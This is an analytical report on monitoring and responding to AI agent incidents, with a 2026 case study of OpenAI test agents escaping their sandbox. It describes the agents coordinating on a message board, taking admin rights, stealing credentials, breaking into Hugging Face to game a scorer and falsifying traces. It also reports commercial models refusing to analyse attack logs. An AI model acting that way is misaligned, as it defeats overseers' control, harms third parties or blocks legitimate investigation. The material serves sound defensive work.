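Real frequencies are hard to find. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* repeats one from a BleepingComputer article sponsored by an identity-security vendor. According to the article, an unnamed AI laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or one in about 23,500. The monitor from the example would catch five or six of the incidents and raise about 1,410 false alerts, for a precision of 0.4%. The laboratory could count only the incidents it found, so the true frequency may be higher.

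A detector's false alert rate also depends on whether it is measured per command or per user request. The same article reports that coding agents asked to run about 1.28 million commands in four weeks, in response to about 132,000 user requests, or almost ten commands per request. If a check wrongly flags 1% of harmless commands, and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alert in nearly 10% of requests with ten harmless commands (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

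### Adding a second check

The company can run a second check with the same error rates on just the 10,089 flagged sessions. If its errors are independent of the first check's, it flags 90% of the 90 unsafe sessions, which is 81, and 1% of the 9,999 harmless ones, which is about 100. Precision rises from 0.9% to about 45%, and the work for staff falls from 840 hours to 15. Recall falls from 90% to 81%, because the first check missed ten unsafe sessions and the second misses nine more.

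The two checks are independent if the second is no more likely to flag a harmless session that the first flagged than any other harmless session. This is often untrue. Suppose a fifth of the false alarms, about 2,000, come from the company's security testers, who search for passwords as part of their job. A second monitor that reads the same traces will probably flag them too. If it flags all 2,000, and 1% of the other 8,000, about 2,080 false alerts remain alongside the 81 true ones. Precision is then under 4%, much lower than the second check's error rates would produce if the checks were independent.

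The second check should therefore use evidence that the first one lacks. In Snowflake's trial, for example, the alerts about its security testers disappeared once the detector took their authorised work into account. Running a different model on the same trace may also help, which supports the October practices' advice to cross-check facts with models from another family. But two unrelated models can make the same mistake if the trace doesn't show what the user was allowed to do.

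### Estimating what every source missed

Neither check finds the ten sessions that the first check passed as harmless. Staff could look for them in a random sample of unflagged sessions, but a sample of 10,000 would have only about a one in ten chance of including any of them. Comparing two sources that detect incidents separately takes much less work.

Suppose the monitor finds 60 confirmed incidents in a year and staff report 20, of which 15 are also among the monitor's 60. The monitor has found 15 of the 20 staff cases, or 75%. If it finds 75% of all incidents, its 60 cases imply a total of 80:

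total ≈ found by monitor × found by staff / found by both = 60 × 20 / 15 = 80

Together the two sources found 65 different incidents (60 + 20 − 15), so they missed about 15. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked ones in a second catch.

With only 20 staff cases, the estimate is rough. A monitor that catches 15 of 20 could plausibly have a true recall between 53% and 89%, which puts the total between about 68 and 113. If staff fail to notice that a complaint and an alert concern the same session, they undercount the overlap and the estimated total becomes too high.

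More seriously, the method again assumes independence, meaning that the monitor must be no more likely to find an incident that staff report than one they overlook. In practice, staff and the monitor tend to catch the same conspicuous incidents, such as deleted files, and miss the same quiet ones, such as a slightly wrong figure in a report. The invented numbers below produce the same three counts as before, even though the true total is 200 incidents.

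| | Real incidents | Found by monitor | Found by staff | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 48 | 45 | 16 | 15 |
| Quiet | 152 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 20 | 15 |

The formula still gives 80, so the company believes it has missed 15 incidents when it has missed 135. If a monitor has flagged every case that staff reported, as OpenAI's had, the formula's estimate of missed incidents is zero.

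When both sources are more likely to include conspicuous cases, the estimate is too low and is best treated as a minimum. Estimating each type of failure separately reduces the error. In the example, doing so would at least reveal that no quiet case appears in both sources, and without any overlap the formula cannot be used to estimate their number. That would be a reason for the company to look harder for quiet incidents, for instance by planting some.

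### Triage in order

*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), divides triage into three parts: verifying that there is an incident, assessing its impact and assigning a priority. For an agent, those parts work best as six steps. The example here is an alert that the online shop's refund agent has refunded order 5013 during a task about order 5012.

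Staff first copy the trace, the policy page that the agent read, and the model and prompt versions, and they stop any automatic deletion. CoSAI wants these copies made before containment (the measures that stop further damage), because containment can destroy evidence. If someone moves the lost-parcels page to the right folder before it is copied, nobody can later show what the agent found. But if an agent is issuing a refund every three seconds, staff can't wait for a careful copy. Blocking its refund tool stops the loss and keeps its memory and files intact, whereas deleting the session would erase them.

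Staff then link the event to an agent and a task. The article relayed by Lebanon24 argues that responders should first ask whose credentials the agent used, because its intention is usually still unknown. The credentials identify the agent and its permissions, and the task record shows that the customer asked only about the kettle.

The third step is to establish which limit the agent crossed. Here the refunds broke the limit set by the task, though each stayed within the payment service's €300 limit. CoSAI has responders classify the incident by type of attack during triage, but responders can leave the cause to the investigation.

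Staff should next score the actual harm and the possible harm separately, because a single score tends to reflect only what has already happened. The shop has lost €310, but the agent could repeat the mistake in any chat where it reads the same page. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) scored a case in which an agent platform exposed its database. They rated the actual harm at 2 to 3 on a five-point scale and the harm an attacker could have caused at 4 to 5.

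Staff then look for repeats by searching for other sessions with the same page, model version or unusual tool call. National Law Review reports that the October practices also call for checks on similar agents, which may have been involved or may have the same faulty control. Repeated events can all look minor when staff judge them one at a time. Gomez and colleagues cite the chatbot Grok, which produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour at the peak of a wave of such images. A single image might rate a 2 or 3, so a team that scored each report separately might never escalate any of them. Gomez and colleagues suggest grouping incidents that share a technical fault, a model capability or a context of use, and scoring the group. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to combine related computer incidents that have the same root cause.

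Finally, someone decides whether to pause the agent and how much of the system to pause with it. This decision sometimes has to come before the other five steps are finished.

### Escalating a near miss

A near miss easily ends up at the bottom of the queue because nobody has a loss to report. A company can avoid this by setting criteria in advance and escalating any near miss that meets at least one. The criteria below draw on Gomez and colleagues and the October practices; the examples are invented.

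| Reason to escalate | Example in which nobody was harmed |
|---|---|
| The harm would have been severe or irreversible | An agent tries to delete the only backup, and the storage service refuses |
| Luck or a single safeguard prevented it | An agent emails patient files to an address that happens not to exist |
| Other systems have the same weakness | A shared tool accepts orders from agents that should only read prices |
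| It has happened before from the same cause | Supervisors refuse the same kind of extra refund 12 times in a week |
| The agent acted against oversight | An agent tries to switch off its own logging |

The last criterion applies even if the possible harm looks small, because a company can't rely on its records of an agent that tampers with them. Gomez and colleagues likewise call for immediate escalation without proof of harm if a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone removes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or if the developer loses control. They reason that the developer may see the dangerous event but not its consequences. If someone copies the weights, for example, any harm happens on computers that the developer can't observe.

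They tested eight such criteria, meant to decide whether a case needs an international response, on ten incidents. That is a higher bar than for escalation within a company. Five incidents qualified for escalation, two for a lower-level alert and three for neither. The exposed database met the near-miss criterion, but the process discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the researchers themselves call a near miss. The severity scores were also less clear than the results suggest. The researchers report that the Grok images passed the test for severe harm when counted together, but did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm. The researchers chose both the criteria and the cases, so the test is better at exposing gaps than at showing that the criteria work.

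For harms that never stop, one proposal is to escalate when the rate, the severity or the group affected changes abnormally. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will have some conversations every day that make a vulnerable person worse, so a rule that escalates every case would trigger constantly. The company could instead set a tolerated rate and escalate only abnormal changes, much as banks do with fraud losses. This works only if people agree on the tolerated rate beforehand, which they may be uncomfortable writing down.

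### Who must be able to decide

An escalation rule is of little use if nobody on duty can stop the agent. In CoSAI's example of how to divide responsibilities, an incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline, and engineers carry out both. Lawyers are informed of the declaration but consulted before the model goes offline. An agent that is deleting files could delete many more while the company waits for a lawyer, so the company should settle the legal questions in advance and let the person on duty act.

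Restarting calls for more authority than stopping because a mistaken restart can repeat the incident, whereas a mistaken stop usually causes a delay. According to The Vanguard USA, the October practices have organisations start or resume runs only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. Requiring less authority to stop also protects the analyst, who may hesitate to pause a profitable product if she will have to defend the decision alone.

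A company sometimes can't stop the damage from an incident itself. Lebanon24 describes a leak at OpenCode, which offers a coding agent. The company told 1.4% of the users of its hosted service that their access keys for AI providers had been exposed. Some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the provider that issued a key can cancel it, and it does so at the request of the account holder, who may not know about the leak. An escalation plan therefore needs outside contacts, including someone at each provider who can cancel a key at night.

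### CoSAI and the October practices compared

Both documents build on NIST's general guide to computer incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). They differ mainly in the events they cover. CoSAI focuses on attacks on AI systems in ordinary business use. It lists "rogue agentic AI" as a type of incident, with the example of an agent that closes a curtain because the user said "thanks", but all six of its sample playbooks (prepared sequences of response steps) deal with attacks. The US practices cover agents that exceed their limits without an attacker directing them, mainly in training and evaluation.

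A company that relied only on CoSAI's playbooks could miss such cases. The prompt injection playbook begins with a check for hostile instructions and ends if there are none, so it would not raise an alert about the refund agent, which misread a genuine policy page.

The US text gives more detail on stopping an agent and keeping it stopped. National Law Review lists automatically shutting down the affected run, pausing similar agents, cancelling credentials, and searching for anything the agent left behind to regain access, such as hidden code. CoSAI is more specific about how to contain different types of system. It suggests resetting the memory of an assistant that has one, quarantining the source for an assistant that retrieves documents, and removing an agent's tools. CoSAI also includes sign-in events and the identity behind each action among the records to collect. TechRadar criticises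 the US practices for leaving identity out of the layers they name for monitoring.

CoSAI's playbooks don't always follow its own advice on evidence. If the hostile text came from a retrieved document, the first step in the prompt-injection playbook is to filter or remove that text. The next is to alert the security team, and the last is to record the incident. There is no step for copying the document. A company that automates this playbook should add that step at the start, or its analysts may receive an alert about text that no longer exists.

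### Automatic pausing and the cost of false alarms

People are often too slow to stop an agent. The refund agent issued all three refunds in seven seconds. According to MeriTalk, participants at NIST's May workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than responders can react. A review within 30 minutes of a session's end, like OpenAI's, can limit later damage but can't prevent the first harm. Only software can prevent it, but software also acts just as quickly on false alarms.

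Whether automatic stopping is worthwhile depends on the monitor's precision, the cost of stopping a safe session and the cost of letting an unsafe one continue. Suppose each wrongly stopped session costs the shop €3 because an employee has to finish the chat. If the single monitor from the first example stops every session it flags, its 9,999 mistakes cost about €30,000, or €333 for each of the 90 unsafe sessions it stops. That is slightly more than the €310 cost of a failure like the refunds, so stopping would not quite be worthwhile. An independent second check reduces the mistakes to about 100, which cost €300, or €3.70 for each of the 81 unsafe sessions stopped. Stopping is then clearly worthwhile. For an agent that could publish medical records, even the first monitor would probably be good enough.

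The platform can also hold a flagged tool call for a few seconds while the second check runs. Most false alarms then cause a short delay instead of a lost session. Holding a call is less suitable where the delay itself does harm, for example halfway through a database migration or in a system that dispatches ambulances. Such systems need a safe state to fall back on before anyone connects an automatic stop.

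The scope of a pause matters as much as its speed. If the shop runs 200 copies of its agent and pauses all of them after each alert, one false alarm can shut down customer service. Japan AISI warns that companies which can't tell how far an incident extends may suspend far more of the system than necessary. A pause can also be too narrow. ExecutiveGov reports from the workshop that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can reach other services, so responders may have to cancel its credentials as well. A sensible compromise is to let software hold a call or suspend one agent's access after a single alert, but require a second check or a person's approval before it pauses every copy. The US agencies' broader automatic pause suits training and testing, where a false alarm delays an experiment but doesn't affect customers.

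According to The Vanguard USA, the October practices also call for shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering. A company that stops all its agents whenever the monitor fails will lose some working hours to ordinary technical faults. If it lets them continue, an agent or attacker that disables the monitor can act unobserved. Agents that only read public information could reasonably continue, but those that move money should stop.

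### Confirming that a restart is safe

An agent that runs normally after a restart may still have the same fault. Eurasia Review argues that the company should be able to show that it withdrew the affected access, inspected the environment, reproduced the original failure where safe, and tested the new controls against a similar challenge.

Reproducing the failure takes more than one attempt because agents behave differently from run to run. If a fault appears in one run in ten, a single rerun will look clean 90% of the time even if nobody has fixed it. The chance that 30 reruns would all look clean with the fault still present is about 4%. A new control is easier to test than the agent because staff can replay the recorded tool calls and see whether the control blocks them. National Law Review mentions such a replay among the US agencies' checks before a restart, along with a written record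 of the decision and the remaining risk.

For incidents that occur during training, the US agencies warn against recovery methods that reinforce the unwanted behaviour or make it harder to detect. For example, if a developer penalises the model each time the monitor raises an alert, the model could learn to avoid triggering alerts while continuing to exceed its limits.

### When legal reporting periods start

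The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident under Article 73 of the EU AI Act as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must report no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if a person has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete first report and add to it later.

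California's SB 53 requires the developer of a frontier model to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering that risk.

Both periods therefore start when the company learns of the incident, not when the unsafe action occurs. If an incident stays hidden for 72 days, as the fabricated police tip did, none of those days count toward the 15. Neither law specifies whether an unread alert counts as awareness or discovery. A company that left a correct alert in a queue for three weeks would struggle to argue that it knew nothing, so it is safer to count from the first credible alert. Staff should record when the alert arrived, when someone first read it and when they confirmed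 the incident, because a regulator may ask about all three.

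## How AI incidents of 2026 were discovered

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies have published accounts detailed enough to trace the discovery signal by signal. OpenAI staff saw a first sign around 26 May, but the company didn't recognise what its agents had done until 20 July, about 55 days later.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that tests whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to find out what the models could do without them. The agents ran in a sandbox that should have kept them off the internet, but they could install software from an internal package server called Artifactory. Most of the activity came from an internal research model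 that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers, played a smaller part.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another came from this unsolved group. Agents that couldn't solve their task looked for other ways to pass, and the package server was one of the few systems they could reach. They used it to leave notes for one another and to connect to the internet.

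### The signals at OpenAI

| Date | Signal and source | What staff concluded | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Not reported | Not reported |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a search for open network connections | ExploitGym agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
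| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after the package server failed | Someone had gained administrator rights on the server | Took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI's own data might be affected | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related requests | ExploitGym agents were responsible, with no known link to Hugging Face | Began to stop the runs |
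| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored outside OpenAI | OpenAI's agents had probably carried out the break-in | Informed Hugging Face, blocked ExploitGym and cut network access |

The agents had been misusing the package server for weeks before the first of these signals. They wrote their first file to it on 20 April. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking others to upload it, and by the next day other agents had found such notes. Agents first reached the internet through the server on 26 May.

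OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone acted on what this team saw, or whom the team told. Almost six weeks later, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its importance.

The delay may have been especially harmful because the research model was still learning, and an unsafe action can become more common if nobody catches it during training. OpenAI says that the agents that set up a new message board in July had been trained while the old board and the route to the internet were available. When the company later reviewed its training records, it found that the model had probed its surroundings more and more often. Some agents had been rewarded for results they reached by doing things they were not allowed to do.

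Agents gained administrator rights on the server on the evening of 26 June. The next day, responders correctly traced the port sweep to ExploitGym and discovered the message board, but escalation failed and the run continued. OpenAI doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce traffic that looks like hacking, which gave the responders an innocent explanation. Snowflake dealt with a similar problem by comparing its security testers' activity with their authorised work. The same comparison would have made the ExploitGym agents' activity look suspicious, because their tasks didn't include attacking OpenAI's own package server.

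The alert on 5 July came from a fault in the service, not a security rule. The agents had overloaded the server, which stopped working late on 4 July. Staff restoring it found an unauthorised user account and software that had been added to the server and could run commands. They preserved the server's storage, which investigators could later use, and closed the weaknesses they knew about. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that develops Artifactory.

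This repaired the server but left the agents' behaviour unchanged. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. Agents probably made these attempts, in which case they were near misses and a sign that the agents were still looking for a way out. Staff could also have taken the failures as evidence that the repair had worked, but OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone noticed them at the time. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw.

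### The alert that led to the discovery

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI does not report that any of its own alerts from those days led staff to discover it. The alert on 19 July concerned a later attack by agents on OpenAI's infrastructure. The company says this attack played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Without it, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn what the agents had done at Hugging Face.

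Nor did the alert stop the later attack in time to prevent serious damage:

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The security tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine outside their container |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account on the package server |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |

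Responders made the first stop five and a half hours after the alert, and the agents did most of the damage in that time. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI reports no use of these credentials against the tool, but an agent that can reach the monitoring system could block the next alert. This is a practical reason to store such credentials separately from those of the monitored systems.

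Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas. Agents had created the accounts and had used the storage areas for messages. New administrator accounts are rare on most servers, and a simple rule could have raised an alert for each one. OpenAI doesn't say whether it had such a rule.

The link to Hugging Face emerged the same day. According to Willison, OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. OpenAI's responders had traced some of the agents' files to an account at an outside storage company and found the credentials among them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own break-in, and its investigators had also come across the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Together, the three matching clues were strong evidence that both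 companies were investigating the same event.

The companies had already been in contact on 17 July, when OpenAI asked about its own data. It isn't clear whether Hugging Face had found the server's name by then. If it had, exchanging a short list of suspicious addresses and accounts might have revealed the link three days earlier. Companies often share such lists after an attack so that others can search their logs for the attacker. OpenAI would also have had to consider that the attacker might be one of its own agents.

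Stopping the affected models took longer than identifying them. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down another version still in light use. A company that wants to pause an agent therefore needs a current list of every copy and variant, including those that only a few researchers use.

### How Hugging Face found the intruder

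Hugging Face discovered the break-in much sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that a language model triages the company's security logs to separate real signals from daily noise. The company recognised the break-in when it correlated several signals, as no single alert had revealed the intruder.

The disclosure doesn't give the time of this discovery, but the published timelines imply that it came at most about 58 hours after Hugging Face's systems first returned confidential data to an agent. OpenAI's account dates that first return to 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face published its own timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), it dates the last recorded action to 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team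 had cut network access.

OpenAI says the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. The detailed timeline is more critical of the company's monitoring than the first announcement was. According to noze's summary, several security systems, including the SIEM, produced signals during the attack, but their severity wasn't raised as it should have been and the signals weren't connected in time. The two accounts are compatible if the signals that exposed the intruder were correlated only near the end.

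The attack also ran over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day. This suggests slow paging contributed to the delay, although the company doesn't say how long any alert waited. Faster paging helps only if the software rates the alert as serious, so the change depends on better correlation.

In an article for SANS, a security training organisation, Rob T. Lee similarly says the start was slow because the agents' early probes were low-confidence signals, each below the threshold for escalation. Lee co-wrote the post-mortem he describes, which Hugging Face's responders reviewed. A combined risk score, like the one Canale tested, is meant to catch such weak signals. If each probe had a weight of 0.1, twelve probes close together would give a risk of 1 − 0.9¹² = 0.72, just above Canale's alert threshold of 0.7.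 But the SIEM would have to link the probes, which is difficult when an attacker works from many short-lived machines.

Lee also recommends decoy credentials, because agents can't easily tell them from real ones. Within two days, the agents in this case had collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and messaging system, and had tried many of them. A decoy among these might well have produced a clear alert on the Saturday. However, nobody has tested this on the agents involved, and they could have ignored any decoy that didn't seem useful for their task.

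### Reconstructing more than 17,000 events

Once Hugging Face had found the intruder, it had to establish what the intruder had done. It recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. noze gives the number for each day:

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escape from the sandbox and preparation |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Searching for ways in |
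| 11 July | 7,677 | Break-in and spread to other systems |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Use of stolen credentials |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying of data and cleanup |

These figures don't measure how much Hugging Face's monitoring could detect during the attack. The first two days were mostly before the break-in, and the agents spent only about two and a half days inside the company's infrastructure, according to the original text that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Investigators also recovered logs from an outside computer that the agents used as a base. A complete reconstruction weeks later can make an attack look more obvious than it was to the people on duty.

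Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the records and says this took hours instead of the usual days. Its first attempt failed because the commercial models it tried refused to process real attack commands, as their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, so it also didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. It advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident.

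A simple search of the logs revealed only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken, because the agents had encoded their traffic. A company that stopped there could have believed it had replaced every stolen credential when most were still valid. Some evidence remained ambiguous even after decoding. SANS reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because responders couldn't distinguish leftover test code from real malicious software.

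The confirmed loss was small for an attack on this scale. noze reports that the agents gained access to five datasets with solutions to security tests, and that Hugging Face found no damage to the models, datasets or software its customers use. The agents also had write access to the company's source code, but reviewers found no unauthorised changes to the finished products.

Some of the evidence was public while the attack was still under way. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article by a security vendor, describes two public repositories in which the agents stored tools and stolen files. The vendor's monitoring automatically catalogued 544 items uploaded between the evening of 11 July and the early hours of 12 July. If a person had examined these files at once and recognised their origin, a warning could have reached Hugging Face more than a day before it cut the agents off.

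### What the agents' own records added

Hugging Face could see from its own logs what the intruder did, but had to infer why. When it announced the break-in, it didn't know which model was responsible. It later concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on their test. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation that the agents suspected it of hosting the solutions.

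OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 traces.

They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also reached a different conclusion about the motive. The agents already knew how to produce the answers to their tasks, but believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained them. The agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI hadn't implemented such a check.

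These findings show that reviewing one session at a time can be misleading, because a trace might contain only a request for technical help or a reply to another agent. The scale of the attack becomes visible only when a program links messages across hundreds of sessions. Even then, the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also lacked a small part of the relevant activity.

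The agents also tried to falsify their traces. In roughly 7% of the traces that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, they made parts of the record show a different command from the one they ran. All the examples were small in scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a separate, more reliable copy of the record. Still, the falsified traces are another reason to compare an agent's log with records kept by the network or by the systems that receive its commands.

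### Would present monitoring have caught it?

Before the incident, OpenAI already used models to monitor its internal coding agents, but this monitoring focused on coding rather than research runs such as ExploitGym. The company is now extending it to training and evaluation, and aims to cover every model with access to tools. OpenAI claims its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team "more than a day" before the break-in.

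This is OpenAI's retrospective estimate, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their assignment. Still, part of the claim is plausible, because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. One wrote "We've found other agents!" when it discovered the board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message.

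With so many agents, even a poor monitor could have noticed something. Suppose a monitor recognises the problem in only 10% of the sessions involved, and its errors are independent. The chance that it flags at least one of 50 sessions is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

Real errors are rarely independent, but recall is probably not the weakest part of OpenAI's claim.

False alarms are a greater concern. OpenAI says that, with the benefit of hindsight, it improved its ability to find the behaviour seen in this incident. A monitor that developers have adjusted after studying an attack should recognise that attack. The company doesn't say how often this monitor would have paged staff about harmless sessions during the same weeks. ExploitGym alone involved tens of thousands of agents in July. If a monitor paged staff about one harmless session in a thousand, 30,000 harmless sessions would produce 30 false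 pages, and a page about a real incident could arrive among them.

If the break-in began when Hugging Face's systems first returned confidential data, the agents had already been back on the internet for more than three days. A page "more than a day" before the break-in could therefore have come more than two days after they got out. Even a page exactly one day before could have prevented the break-in, because the agents didn't find the 14 Hugging Face user credentials that they shared on the board until later that morning. OpenAI's wording allows for an earlier page, but the company gives no exact time.

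Most importantly, the estimate supports the claim that OpenAI would have had a timely warning, but not that it would have prevented the attack. On 27 June, responders received an alert, found the right evaluation and learned about the message board, but they let the run continue. Similar staff with similar instructions might have made the same decision in July.

OpenAI could provide better evidence by running the monitor on records from other months that its developers hadn't used to improve it. Independent reviewers could then count the real problems it found and the false alarms it sent to staff. A live test with planted incidents would also measure how long staff take to respond, which can't be measured by replaying old records.

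### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's most severe alerts now page responders at any hour, and responders can end the experiment involved. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are now expected to pause the activity.

Under the new rule, a run should stop after an alert unless staff can show that the alert is false. In June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The responders on 27 June couldn't have shown that the alert was false, because their investigation had confirmed that the activity was real. A pause that day would have come two weeks before the break-in. It might not have prevented a later attack by itself, since OpenAI restarted the evaluations within two days of rebuilding the server in July.

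On 19 July, a pause that began 30 minutes after the alert would have started at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. This assumes that the alert would have paged the teams at once and that they could have stopped every affected run quickly. OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule for alerts from its monitor models, and it isn't clear whether the rule also applies to alerts from network or identity tools.

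OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity, which is separate from the 30-minute period described above. Neither period includes the time between the agent's action and its detection, which could be long if the monitor runs only after the session ends, as with OpenAI's coding agents.

The rule also depends on staff, who are "expected" to pause the activity. OpenAI is still working on software that would stop an evaluation if nobody answers a page. It is also developing a tool to find and stop all runs of one type. Responders had no such tool on 19 July. The company hasn't published how often the rule has led to a pause, how many of those pauses were unnecessary or whether staff have ever missed the limit, so outsiders can't judge how well the rule works.

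Other planned changes address the failures of May and June more directly. OpenAI is writing escalation criteria that cover attempts to cross a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. It also intends to specify who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart. With such criteria, the team that saw the message board in May would probably have known whom to tell, even if nobody could yet point to any harm.

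### Other incidents and the difference between detection and disclosure

Few other incidents of 2026 have such a complete public record. The table compares this one with four others, and "unconfirmed" means this report has no firm answer.

| Incident | First action | Discovery | Discoverer | Signal | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, from the company's side | 11 July | By 13 July | Security team | Correlated security signals | 16 July |
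| The same attack, from OpenAI's side | 8 July, when agents regained internet access | 20 July | Incident responders, with Hugging Face | Identity alert and matching credentials | 21 July |
| Unauthorised actions in the UK AI Security Institute's tests | July | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| False tip to Philadelphia police by an Anthropic model | 18 July | About 28 September | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
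| Breach that OpenAI reported to Australia | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 84 days after the breach |
| Copilot's use of confidential emails | 21 January or earlier | By 3 February | Customers | Reports to Microsoft | 3 February |

In the British tests, the maintainer who rejected an agent's code may have noticed a problem with it without knowing that an AI agent had proposed it. Someone still had to connect the proposal with the test before the investigators could learn of the event.

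The false police tip went undetected for 72 days, which gives the date of its discovery. The 84 days in the Australian case end at the notification, so they don't give a discovery date.

The same problem affects summary figures. Manifold Security gives a median of 70 days from first action to disclosure, which doesn't show how long detection took. A company that detects an incident after 2 days and one that takes 69 days would contribute the same figure if both disclosed after 70 days, although the first has much better monitoring.

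If the organisation responsible always makes the first disclosure, the median detection delay can't exceed the median time to disclosure of 70 days, because an organisation can't disclose an incident before detecting it. This reasoning fails when a victim discloses the incident first. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI recognised its own part in it. If a database used the first public announcement as the date of disclosure, OpenAI's recorded time to disclosure would be shorter than its actual detection delay.

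The choice of first action makes an even larger difference. OpenAI's detection delay was 9 days counted from the break-in at Hugging Face, 12 days from when agents regained internet access, 55 days from their first internet access in May, and 91 days from the first file they wrote to the package server in April. The 9-day figure shows how quickly OpenAI discovered the harm to Hugging Face. The 55-day figure better shows how long its agents had been exceeding their limits before the responsible people understood the problem, because their forbidden internet access already breached the limits OpenAI had set.
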